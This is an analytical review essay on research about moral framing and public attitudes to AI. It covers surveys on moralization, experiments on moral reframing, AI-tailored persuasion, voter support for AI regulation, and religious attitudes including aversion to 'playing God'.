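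These experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to warnings of human extinction. Each persuasive text included a factual example of a disadvantage, and no such example exists for extinction by AI. Participants judged a single tool that police forces or employers already use, whereas people who heed a warning about extinction must believe a prediction and accept limits on a whole industry. Compromise may also mean something different when the risk is extinction, because people who disagree about a hiring algorithm can agree to use it for some jobs, but someone who expects a system to kill everybody has little reason to accept a policy halfway between building it and not building it. The moral messages were also secular, so the results don't show how people would respond to an appeal to God or scripture.

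### Fairness, rights, justice and responsibility

The harm and liberty messages worked equally well against surveillance, but a campaigner could appeal to many other values. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit think tank that advises campaigners on communication, tested several of them in messages about biased AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online surveys of a total of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants first read a short message, which stayed on their screen for at least 30 seconds, while others went straight to the questions.

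Five of the twelve messages in the second survey, which had 2,931 participants, made an explicit appeal to a value or a duty.

| Value | Argument in the message | Published survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Everyone should have what they need to do well, but companies can use AI in ways that keep resources from some people | None |
| Rights | Everyone has fundamental rights, and AI can violate them | None |
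| Justice | Everyone deserves impartial treatment, but AI does disproportionate harm to communities that have already suffered discrimination | Readers were more aware that biased AI harms communities of colour and low-income communities; no effect size |
| Collective responsibility | Society has a duty to make sure AI benefits the public, and is failing in it | None |
| Government responsibility | The government has that duty, and is failing in it | None |

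Based on the surveys, focus groups and interviews, FrameWorks Institute recommends the appeal to justice. The published results don't show that it did better than the other messages, or how much better it did than no message. With twelve messages and several outcomes, a few differences would reach statistical significance by chance.

The justice message's wording also gave it an advantage. It described AI as doing disproportionate harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and the survey then asked whether biased AI could harm racial and ethnic minorities. The fairness and rights messages mentioned the same communities but referred to lost opportunities and violated rights, not harm. Readers of the justice message may therefore have been repeating what they had just read. To test the effect of the value itself, researchers would need to keep the claim about harm the same in every message.

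FrameWorks Institute published figures for some of its metaphors, including two messages that bear on moral blame. Both explained that AI results "echo" society's biases, and one added that AI serves the interests of powerful people while the rest have very little control. Compared with the control group, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher among people who read the message about power and 1.75% higher among those who read only about bias. Accusing the powerful seems to have increased agreement, but the control group read nothing, so part of both effects may come from reading about AI.

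The surveys also asked whether people supported policies such as mandatory bias checks and a right to sue AI companies. The published figures don't cover these answers, so it isn't clear whether any of the messages raised support for new laws.

Moral arguments may also change which risks people discuss. When moderators in the focus groups introduced examples of injustice in policing, health care and child welfare, participants talked less about AI as a threat to human existence and more about preventing harm. FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it regards existential fears as a distraction based on a misconception, though a campaigner who worries about extinction would count it as a failure. The groups had only 36 participants and met in August 2023, when far fewer people had used capable chatbots.

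### People who would object even if AI were safe

Some people object to AI on moral grounds without prompting from researchers. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues, looks for such objections in news headlines, surveys and a task in which people could choose whether to use AI.

The headline study covers 69,890 American media headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about genetically modified organisms and vaccines, two technologies with well-known moral opponents. According to another version of the paper's abstract, moral language about AI surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. However, headlines show how journalists write, and a moral word may come from a defender of AI as easily as from a critic.

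The surveys asked representative samples of Americans about several applications, and between 6% and 44% of participants opposed a given application outright. Most opponents showed consequence insensitivity, meaning that they would still oppose the application even if it proved safe and beneficial. Most also showed quantity insensitivity, the view that a little of something is as wrong as a lot of it, and universalism, the view that it is wrong everywhere, including in places where people accept it.

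Even a majority of opponents can be a small share of the public. If just over half of opponents were insensitive to consequences, they would make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed application and 22% for the most opposed. The share of opponents who were insensitive to consequences also varied. An earlier version of the paper, with only two surveys, found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of four applications (AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI).

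The researchers invited some participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who scored one standard deviation above average on moralization used AI 42% less than people with average scores.

The surveys came before the task, so the task cannot have produced the moral attitudes. But the result is still a correlation, and the moral attitudes may not have caused the behaviour. People who had tried AI and found it unreliable, or who enjoy doing their own work, might score higher on moralization and also use AI less. Even so, this is better evidence than most surveys offer, because people gave up a real advantage rather than just saying they would.

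### Is an objection on principle an unreasoning one?

An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, based on two surveys, interpreted the results as support for the idea that people first form moral attitudes to AI and then find reasons to justify them. If that is right, arguing with opponents of AI about their stated reasons will rarely change their minds, because their opposition does not depend on those reasons.

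People who show consequence insensitivity, meaning that their objection does not depend on the consequences named in the question, may still have thought about it. Somebody may oppose legal AI because she believes that a defendant has a right to be judged by a human being who can answer for the verdict. She would still oppose it if the software made fewer mistakes than judges do. Most people would oppose the sale of votes on similar grounds, even if an economist showed that buyers and sellers both gained.

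The question also doesn't specify who benefits. An illustrator who believes that a company trained its image generator on her drawings without permission may accept that the product is safe and that millions of people enjoy it, but still object because those benefits don't undo the taking of her work. Other participants may not believe that the technology could ever be safe, and may answer based on the world they expect rather than the one the question describes.

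The researchers also used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that looks for hidden variables behind patterns of answers. They found that a single variable accounted best for people's moral attitudes to different uses of AI, meaning that someone who moralized one use tended to moralize the others. They interpret this as a general moral sentiment about AI rather than separate judgments of each use's risks and benefits. But a general principle would produce the same pattern. For example, someone who objects to any system trained on other people's work without consent has the same reason to reject chatbots, image generators and legal software.

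Their more telling evidence is that people who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it rather than moral ones, even after indicating that practical consequences would not change their minds. In some cases this does look like rationalization, but it may also be tact, because people often choose reasons they expect a stranger to accept. A person can also have both kinds of objection. Someone who thinks AI companions are degrading and also bad for teenagers isn't being dishonest if she mentions only the harm to teenagers.

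The four-study versions of the paper are more cautious and conclude that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature". In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) also addresses the objection directly. She accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works. That is a fair reply, because a principle that no evidence could change may protect a prejudice just as well as a right. Many people, for example, have condemned homosexuality regardless of whether it harmed anyone. But her question has to be settled by examining each principle, not by asking about consequences in a survey.

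An experiment could separate the two explanations better than the existing surveys do. Researchers could tell some opponents of AI art that the system is safe and useful, and tell others that every artist in its training data had agreed and been paid. People who object on principle to the lack of consent should respond only to the second message, while people acting on a gut reaction should respond to neither. The distinction matters to campaigners and companies because arguments could persuade only the people who object on principle.

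### What makes a use of AI unacceptable

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) examined which uses of AI people accept or reject. The study surveyed 589 Americans, in a sample representative by sex, age and political affiliation, about 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each participant saw 12 of them. For each one, they ticked any of five descriptions that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

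Average acceptability ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. Eriksson and colleagues then tested whether the five descriptions could predict these averages. For each of the 100 applications, they fitted a formula to the other 99 and used it to predict the remaining rating. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in the averages, compared with 69.6% when the formula used only risk and benefit.

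For uses by organisations, such as employers, courts and hospitals, a similar formula fitted to those 40 cases was:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Each quality in the formula is measured as the share of participants who ticked it. If the share who call a use unnatural rises from 20% to 60% and everything else stays the same, the formula predicts that acceptability will fall by about one point (0.4 × 2.62). The same rise in the share who call it risky lowers predicted acceptability by about two-thirds of a point. For personal uses, benefit had the largest weight and reduced accountability had almost none, which makes sense because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't have to justify it to anyone.

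The 91.4% figure makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it is, because it is based on averages, which hide most of the disagreement between individuals. Differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. People who dislike a use of AI may also tick every bad description on the list. Eriksson and colleagues tried to remove this effect by calculating each quality separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaging the two. The five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation. This test was deliberately severe, so the true figure may be higher, but the study is correlational and can't show that calling something dishonest makes people reject it.

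Supporters and opponents largely agreed about which uses were risky (r = .69, where 1 is perfect agreement) and agreed fairly well about which were dishonest or unnatural, but they agreed little about which were beneficial (r = .20). An opponent may therefore accept a company's description of the risks and still see no point in the product, so a campaign that lists the product's benefits emphasizes the point the two sides disagree about most.

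In these results, people distinguish sharply between uses of AI, in ways that match recognisable moral concerns. This fits poorly with the idea that opponents have one blanket reaction to AI and invent reasons for it. The finding of a single underlying attitude can still be correct, because it concerns differences between people. One person may be more hostile to AI in general than her neighbour, yet both may think that using it to draft emails is more acceptable than using it to launch missiles.

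Eriksson and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it (r = .22). This makes it less clear why people with high moralization scores used AI less in the grading task. They may have avoided it on principle, or unfamiliarity with AI may have contributed to both their moral objection and their reluctance to use it.

Unnaturalness had the largest weight of any quality for uses by organisations, but neither Kodapanakkal and colleagues nor the FrameWorks Institute tested a message that called AI unnatural. Their moral messages were about harm, liberty, fairness, rights, justice and responsibility. Calling something unnatural is closer to the aversion to playing God and to concerns about purity.

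## Does it help to match the message to the audience's moral values?

A campaigner who called AI unnatural might reach conservatives who ignore warnings about biased algorithms, because purity tends to matter more to conservatives than to liberals. No published experiment appears to have tested this method, called moral reframing, on AI risk. The evidence for it comes from long-running disputes in American politics, such as those over the environment, health care and same-sex marriage.

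### The purity experiment

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) first asked whether liberals and conservatives both see the environment as a moral matter. In one study, 187 people read about a man's ordinary day. He recycled a plastic bottle after lunch in one version and threw it away in another, while a third version didn't mention the bottle. Liberals rated him as less moral when he threw the bottle away (3.59 on a six-point scale) than when he recycled it (4.54). Conservatives' ratings did not differ significantly between the versions.

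The researchers then looked for a cause in the messages people hear. Coders rated 51 environmental videos and 232 newspaper opinion articles for each of the five moral foundations, and care scored highest in both. The pro-environmental messages conservatives had heard mostly appealed to a value that liberals hold more strongly.

Finally, they varied the moral value the message appealed to by randomly assigning 308 people to read one of three texts. The care text described the harm people do to nature and urged readers to protect it. The purity text described how contaminated the environment has become and urged readers to clean and purify it. The third text was a history of neckties. Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on pro-environmental attitudes than those who read the care text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals' attitudes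 did not differ significantly between the three texts. Among readers of the purity text, liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their attitudes.

The experiment is weak evidence about committed conservatives because its sample leaned left. Its results for "conservatives" describe a person one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, who scores about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), barely past the midpoint.

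The texts also came with different pictures. The care text showed tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked earth, while the purity text showed a smog-covered city, a forest full of garbage and a person drinking contaminated water. Someone who cares about tap water but not coral could prefer the purity text without holding purity as a moral value. The purity text disgusted conservatives more than the care text did, and disgust statistically accounted for part of the effect, but a picture of dirty drinking water could disgust people for health reasons.

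### Arguments about four policies

In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) tested the method on four policies, with audiences on both political sides. The table shows how much more the target audience supported each policy after reading the matched argument, on a five-point scale.

| Policy | Participants | Target audience | Matched argument | Compared with | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
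| Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 258 | Conservatives | Purity: lack of insurance means more unclean and infected Americans | Fairness argument | 0.38 |
| High military spending | 306 | Liberals | Fairness: the military helps poor people to gain equal standing | Loyalty and authority argument | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Conservatives | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans | Fairness argument | 0.58 |
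| Same-sex marriage | (same experiment) | Conservatives | Loyalty | Text about skiing | 0.52 |
| English as the official language | 278 | Liberals | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Text about neckties | 0.42 |

Judging from the published standard errors, people's answers varied by about one point around the values predicted from their politics. Each difference is therefore also a rough Cohen's d, so the effects are between about 0.4 and 0.6, which is large for an article of about 300 words.

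The experiment on same-sex marriage is more informative than the first two because it included a neutral text, about skiing. Conservatives who read the fairness argument supported same-sex marriage about as much as those who read the neutral text, while those who read the loyalty argument supported it more. But liberals were slightly less supportive after the loyalty argument than after the fairness argument (by 0.44 points, p = .049).

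The experiment on official English measured participants' values directly instead of inferring them from their politics. People who gave fairness a high weight moved by 0.48 points, while those who gave it a low weight did not move significantly. This is good evidence that it matters whether a message fits the reader's values.

The military experiment suggests how matching a message to an audience's values works. Liberals who read the fairness argument were more likely to agree that the military reduces inequality, and this belief statistically accounted for their greater support. The article had given them a claim about the world that made the policy look fair. A campaigner who wants to do the same for AI needs a true claim that connects AI with something her audience values, rather than just a list of patriotic words.

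*The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, asks why reframing seems to work if the evidence for cultural differences in moral psychology is weak and the theory behind reframing is flawed. One possible answer is that people respond to relevant reasons they had not considered, which does not require five separate moral foundations. Another is that readers assume the writer belongs to their own group. Feinberg and Willer raise that possibility for the purity text. If this is right, part of the effect is closer to a messenger effect than to a framing effect.

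### Replications and failures

Feinberg and Willer later reviewed the research and concluded that moral reframing works across a wide range of polarized topics, though they were judging a method they had helped to establish. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Völkel and Feinberg (2016) tested messages against Donald Trump on 397 people and against Hillary Clinton on 392. Participants supported a candidate less after reading criticism based on their own values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla also describe a field experiment in which tailoring conversations to the moral values each person had expressed made people more favourable to abortion rights.

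A large experiment on environmental messages did not find the effect. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) registered their predictions in advance and analysed answers from 705 Americans. Everyone read a short plea to protect the environment, which for three of the four groups also appealed to loyalty, authority or purity. Participants then rated how likely they were to do things such as composting, and said whether they wanted more information about protecting the environment. None of the three moral messages significantly narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on either measure.

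In the group that read the plain plea, people's intentions were 0.15 points lower for each step to the right on a seven-point political scale. To close that gap, a message would have had to add 0.15 points per step. The estimate for the purity message was −0.03, and the 95% confidence interval reached only 0.08. Purity language may therefore have narrowed the gap by about half at most, whereas in the 2013 experiment the gap in attitudes nearly disappeared.

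The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Feinberg and Willer wrote a full article with pictures, while Kim and colleagues added a few moral phrases to a short text and measured intentions to act, which framing tends to change less than attitudes. Readers probably noticed the moral content, since about two-thirds of people in a pilot test correctly identified the value in each message. But Kim and colleagues also mention another researcher's unpublished replication that failed with a message combining several values, so using more than one may not make the framing work.

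Feinberg and Willer have suggested that some failures are due to how researchers wrote the messages, which may not have stirred the right emotions or sounded right to the audience. They may be right, but this explanation makes the method hard to refute, because anyone can call a message badly written after it fails. It also doesn't help a campaigner, who has to choose her words before she knows how people will react.

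Results on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic also conflict. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite an experiment in which reframed videos weakened American conservatives' anti-mask beliefs for at least a week. *Pandemic Culture Wars* (2023) cites another in which matched moral arguments for masks worked on liberals but not on conservatives.

The original experiments had about 90 to 150 people in each group. Statistically significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect, so a campaigner will probably see smaller effects than those in the table, and sometimes no effect.

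### Care and fairness reach both sides

In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) found that arguments based on care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while arguments based on loyalty, authority and respect for tradition moved only conservatives. This only partly supports the assumption behind moral reframing that each side needs its own argument. The 375 American participants reported their values and politics, took positions on nine moral issues, including health care, military spending and same-sex marriage, and then read short arguments of either kind. Their values were a better predictor than their party loyalties of which arguments would move them.

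If liberal arguments can win over conservatives but conservative arguments rarely win over liberals, public opinion should become more liberal over time. Strimling calls this imbalance a "built-in moral tilt in the debate" in *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* (Institute for Futures Studies). In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) apply a similar theory to 33 issues, using survey data from 94 societies. In their version, arguments from liberty also drive the change.

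This result is in some tension with Feinberg and Willer's earlier experiments, in which the care argument for the environment and the fairness argument for same-sex marriage moved conservatives no more than a neutral text did. Conservatives may have heard those arguments so often that hearing them again made no difference. If so, care and fairness arguments might do better on AI, a newer issue on which fewer people have settled views. This is a guess, and 375 people spread over nine issues are too few to show how the results differ between issues.

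Care and fairness are the better starting point for a warning meant for everyone, such as a televised speech or a public notice. The speaker could say that AI may hurt people who had no say in building it. She could add that leaders have a duty to protect the country, which might win over some more conservatives, though Jansson and Strimling's evidence suggests it would not move liberals. A warning based only on the defilement of something sacred might appeal only to conservatives. But that conclusion assumes that religious language is the same as purity language, which a liberal churchgoer might dispute. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also warn that moral arguments can entrench divisions, and that risk applies to a message about care too.

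### Supporters may not pass the message on

A campaign depends on its supporters to spread its message, and they may dislike language written for the other side. Monica Gamez-Djokic and colleagues studied this problem in five online experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*.

In the first two experiments, 378 and 392 participants read a message for or against abortion rights from a fictional local organization. The message used either individualizing language about autonomy, rights and harm, or binding language about the sanctity of the family, social order and spiritual purity. Liberals were less willing to share the message for abortion rights on social media when it used binding language. Conservatives were about equally willing to share the message against abortion rights with either wording.

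The same pattern appeared in two larger experiments on immigration. In one, 1,468 people judged a message against separating families, and in the other, 922 judged a message for stronger border control. Liberals were slightly more reluctant when they imagined posting in public than when they imagined endorsing a message anonymously, though the evidence for that difference was weaker. In the last experiment, with 389 people, liberals who thought binding language would spread conservative values were less willing to share it, but that link is only a correlation.

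These experiments mostly asked people whether they would share a message in a hypothetical situation, and online samples contain few very conservative people. The binding messages about abortion also mixed moral with spiritual language, so liberals may have been reacting to the religious tone. Dolan notes that future research could separate the two. That would matter for AI because a secular liberal who worries about AI might share a warning about duty but refuse to share one about idols.

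Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla found liberals far more willing to appeal to the other side's values. They asked 249 American liberals to imagine running a local environmental workshop for conservatives and to choose between two opening messages. Seventy-three percent chose the one that used conservative values, mainly because they thought it would work better. Those who refused it were more concerned with being true to their own beliefs, and one wrote that it "felt too disingenuous". Even those who chose it felt slightly less comfortable and sincere about it than they would have about the liberal message.

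The result may overstate enthusiasm for conservative values. Many participants said they had avoided the liberal message because its phrase "greedy corporations" would antagonize conservatives. More participants might have chosen a milder liberal message.

The two findings are compatible because the audiences differ. A liberal speaking to conservatives at the workshop has a clear reason to use their values, but on social media she speaks mostly to people who know her, and they may take the words as her own opinion. A campaign group could therefore give reframed messages to speakers who visit conservative audiences, and use different language in the posts it wants its liberal supporters to share. One weakness of this plan is that anyone can film the speech and post it beside the group's other messages.

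People also rarely think to reframe their arguments unprompted. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer offered participants a chance of a $50 bonus for arguments that would persuade the other side. Only 9% of liberals arguing for same-sex marriage appealed to conservative values, and 34% attacked those values. Among conservatives arguing for official English, 8% appealed to liberal values and 14% attacked them. Training may help. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that students reframed arguments more accurately after an online course.

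### Other ways of matching

A campaigner might ask whether her audience sees the issue as moral before choosing which value to appeal to. Luttrell explains that earlier studies had found that people with moral reasons for an opinion seldom give it up, even when they hear compelling arguments against it. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, Luttrell and colleagues (2019) tested whether the kind of argument makes a difference. One message called recycling harmful and immoral to turn people against it. Moral messages worked better than practical ones on people whose attitude already rested on moral concerns, while practical messages worked better on everyone else.

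This may help explain why moral and practical arguments against surveillance and hiring algorithms persuaded people about equally on average, since each kind of argument may have suited part of the audience. It also suggests different replies to two kinds of AI defender, though nobody has tested either reply. Someone who opposes regulation because it would slow economic growth might listen to an argument about the cost of accidents. Someone who agrees with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation might respond better to a moral argument about the people it could harm.

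Messages that an AI model tailored to each reader were no more persuasive than a generic message in two experiments reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, argued against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on school education (1,819). Some participants read the generic message, some read one tailored to what they had said about themselves at the start of the survey, and others exchanged several messages with the model. Most versions shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The experiments were large enough to detect an advantage of about two points for the tailored messages, but none appeared.

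This result counts against the broad claim that a message works better when its writer knows the reader. It is a weaker test of moral reframing, because the model tailored its messages to demographic and political traits rather than to measured moral values. The researchers also compared one-sentence summaries of the arguments and found that the generic and tailored messages had much the same content. The model had mostly changed the presentation, whereas a reframed message gives a different reason.

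The size of the shifts is another reason to suspect that the early estimates are too high. Feinberg and Willer found differences of 0.4 to 0.6 points, or 10% to 15% of a five-point scale, which is several times the effect of any message in Argyle and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is loose, since Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect on people to one side of their sample, while Argyle and colleagues averaged over everyone.

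### Does the method suit AI?

Moral reframing is meant for issues on which one political side already agrees and the other does not, such as the environment in the United States. AI regulation mostly does not divide Americans this way. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, report strong support for regulating AI among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned voters. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, using a national sample and larger samples in six states.

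| View or policy | Share of American voters |
|---|---|
| AI is "a big threat" or "concerning" | 71% |
| Congress should make AI companies liable for harm to children | about 80% |
| Employers should have to report layoffs caused by AI | 76% |
| Companies should face major penalties if an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| States should be free to regulate AI | 62% |

If the two partisan camps are about equal in size and make up nearly all voters, 80% support overall means at least 60% support in each. The gap could be much wider on whether states should be free to regulate, which 62% support. The institute has publicly opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws, so it is not a neutral party, though Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as they could.

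They also ran an experiment in which each participant heard about one imaginary candidate for Congress, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The two groups differed more over pre-emption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Democratic-aligned voters strongly opposed candidates who supported it. Republican-aligned voters were close to neutral nationally, but in the states that Trump won most heavily, they also turned against Republican candidates who backed it.

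The survey offers a rough comparison of moral messages, because participants rated statements by well-known people without learning who had made them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment and respect justice, solidarity and life. Forty-four percent agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people, their liberty and America's ideals. Thirty-two percent agreed with Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. The statements differ in their claims as well as in the values they appeal to, and participants rated all of them, so the results can't show that any value changed anyone's mind. The closest experiment on matching messages to values is still the one on crime surveillance, which found no sign that matching helped.

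Support for liability is already high in both parties, so a reframed message has few opponents to convert. Reframing might be more useful on pre-emption, where a campaigner could tell undecided Republicans that their own state legislature should have the authority to protect local families. Values also vary within each party, and a warning about purity or duty might make someone who already supports regulation care enough to let the issue influence their vote. Experiments on reframing have mostly measured whether people change sides, so they offer little evidence about this effect.

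## Are religious people more worried about AI, and does talk of God change reactions?

Surveys disagree about whether religious people are warier of AI than others. A campaigner who warns a church that AI is unnatural, or that its makers are playing God, may find that some of the congregation already ask chatbots for moral advice. Experiments on climate change suggest that a religious message can calm people or alarm them, depending on how it portrays God.

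### Anxiety in some surveys, trust in others

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys in which more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. One measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The other asked 411 religious Americans how much they saw AI as a threat. Everyone in the American sample was religious, so that result compares more and less devout people and doesn't show how believers differ from atheists.

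The American survey also tested three possible explanations, or mediators, for the link between religiosity and hostility to AI: progressive views on moral questions, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and aversion to playing God. For example, someone who believes that only humans bear God's image might resent a machine that imitates them. The researchers suggest that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may shape the link. Because they measured everything in surveys, they can't show which attitude came first.

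Other surveys suggest that religious people are less worried about AI. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* found that students in Poland and the United Kingdom who were more religious and practised their religion more often were more willing to express trust in AI. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most varied and most intense feelings.

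These results don't strictly contradict each other, because anxiety differs from trust and Polish students differ from Chilean adults in general. But they make it risky to say that religion itself turns people against AI.

Politics may explain some of these links. *An (Un)Holy Trinity*, a study of climate change, found that people who believed in God were less distressed than others on most measures, but the difference disappeared after controlling for whether people leaned left or right. Politics is less likely to explain attitudes to AI in the United States, where Toscano and Stone found strong support for regulation in both parties. Age and education, however, could easily explain some of the links there.

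AI could also influence religious belief. In an experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, and reading about AI lowered religious conviction. If this also happens outside experiments, people who enjoy AI and read a lot about it may become less religious. Religious people would then look more hostile to AI, even if their faith had no effect on their opinion of it.

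### What people condemn as playing God

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, set out to measure aversion to playing God, one of the mediators that *God or the Machine?* tested. In their simplest test, 82 Americans rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable the same procedures were. The more a procedure seemed like playing God to one group, the less acceptable the other group found it (r = −.50). Using separate groups meant that nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. But with only 19 procedures, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.06 to −.78.

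A further 365 people gave both ratings for four practices.

| Practice | Correlation between "playing God" and moral acceptability |
|---|---|
| Genetically modified food | −.45 |
| Vaccinating children | −.43 |
| Drones that fire missiles autonomously | −.25 |
| Technologies that contribute to climate change | −.17 |

Drones are the closest of these to AI, and the link was weaker for them than for vaccines or modified food, which alter living things. Like drones, chatbots don't alter living things, so the aversion may matter less for them than for biotechnology. This is a guess, since Waytz and Young did not ask about AI itself.

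A seven-statement scale measures how averse people are to playing God in general. They rate statements such as "playing God is morally wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Among 304 Americans, those who scored one standard deviation higher wanted to give the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, 0.30 standard deviations less money. They weren't simply against public spending, because they did not want to cut six other agencies and wanted to give more to the Department of Defense and the federal prisons.

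The link was weaker when real money was involved. In one study, 275 people could keep a 30-cent bonus or give some of it to stem-cell research or to a charity that works against gun violence. In another, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, one of which uses genetically modified rice. People with higher scores gave less to stem-cell research and favoured the charity that did not use modified rice, but both effects were small (0.13 standard deviations). The stem-cell result depends on 11 people who gave unusually large sums. The rice result was no longer significant after Waytz and Young controlled for politics, religiosity and belief in God.

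Even so, some participants in the rice study may have shown the consequence insensitivity that Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found among opponents of AI. The participants had read that the modified rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it.

### Does the aversion depend on believing in God?

Waytz and Young conclude that religion explains little or none of the aversion to playing God. In most of their studies, religiosity and belief in God could not account for the link between the aversion and disapproval of science. When 365 people rated the four practices in the table, believers were no more likely than others to see them as playing God. In studies where religiosity and the aversion were correlated, more religious people usually had a stronger aversion, but people at all levels of religiosity showed it. Waytz and Young suggest that atheists may feel the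 same discomfort and express it as a rule against tampering with nature.

The wording of the scale makes this harder to judge. Four of its seven statements mention God, and one says that decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans. An atheist who is deeply uneasy about gene editing would still have to disagree with that, so the scale probably underestimates the aversion in people without religious belief. Such a scale also partly measures religiosity itself, so using it to explain why religious people dislike AI would be partly circular.

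Religious traditions also differ over what God allows people to do. Waytz and Young point out that Lutherans teach believers to carry out God's will through their own actions, so a Lutheran might see some interventions as a duty. Islam forbids people to claim godhood, but the Sufi tradition lets them take on divine traits so that God can act through them. The participants in these studies were all Americans recruited online, and Waytz and Young did not compare religions.

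People also use the phrase "playing God" for things that have little to do with God or nature. In a pilot study, participants thought that airline executives who conspire to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature. When Waytz and Young later asked people for examples from their own lives, one mentioned deciding which garden insects to kill, and another running a small business. In all these cases, somebody has a great deal of control over others. A listener who hears that AI companies are playing God may therefore think of a few executives with too much power rather than an offence against creation. Spreading that power more widely would satisfy only people who object to its concentration.

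### Novelty makes it worse, and reminders may make it better

Waytz and Young suspected that people object most to powers humans have not used before. They asked 494 Americans to compare an established medical procedure that had known risks with a new one that reduced those risks. People thought the new procedure involved more playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and was slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). Both differences are small, about 0.14 and 0.11 standard deviations.

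A larger study of 903 people found the same result for science but the opposite for law, where people preferred a new way of sentencing drug offenders to the established one. People seem to have objected to novelty only where they felt that something other than human beings should be in charge.

The last study is the only one in which Waytz and Young tried to change how people felt about playing God. They asked some participants to write about a time when they had played God, others about someone they knew doing so, and a control group about cooking a meal. Everyone then rated the 19 scientific procedures. Those who had written about playing God found the procedures more acceptable than the control group (d = 0.20). Waytz and Young think remembering an example made playing God seem less new and less risky.

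In this experiment, Waytz and Young excluded people who said they could not think of an example, which removed many more people from the two playing-God groups (leaving 217 and 208) than from the control group (leaving 318). This is a weakness because, if the excluded people were also the most disapproving, those who remained would look more tolerant. Waytz and Young report that the imbalance does not explain the result, but the result would be more convincing if they had kept everyone in.

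Still, the result should worry campaigners who plan to accuse AI companies of playing God. The accusation might remind listeners of heart transplants and test-tube babies, which critics once condemned as playing God and most people now accept. But writing about one's own life is very different from hearing an accusation, and an angry speech about AI could easily have the opposite effect.

### Christians who fear AI and trust its advice

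*AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports on a November 2025 survey of 1,514 American adults by Barna, a research company that specialises in religion. The survey found a great deal of both trust and fear among practising Christians.

| View | Practising Christians |
|---|---|
| Would trust AI's advice on financial stability | 61% |
| Would trust it on mental and physical well-being | 56% |
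| Would trust it on meaning or purpose in life | 54% |
| Would trust it on spiritual growth | 48% |
| Say AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's | 34% |
| Worry that AI will misinterpret scripture | 83% |
| Worry that people will lose their faith because of AI | 73% |
| Worry that AI will replace pastors or other spiritual leaders | 72% |
| Worry that AI will begin to act as a replacement for God | 65% |

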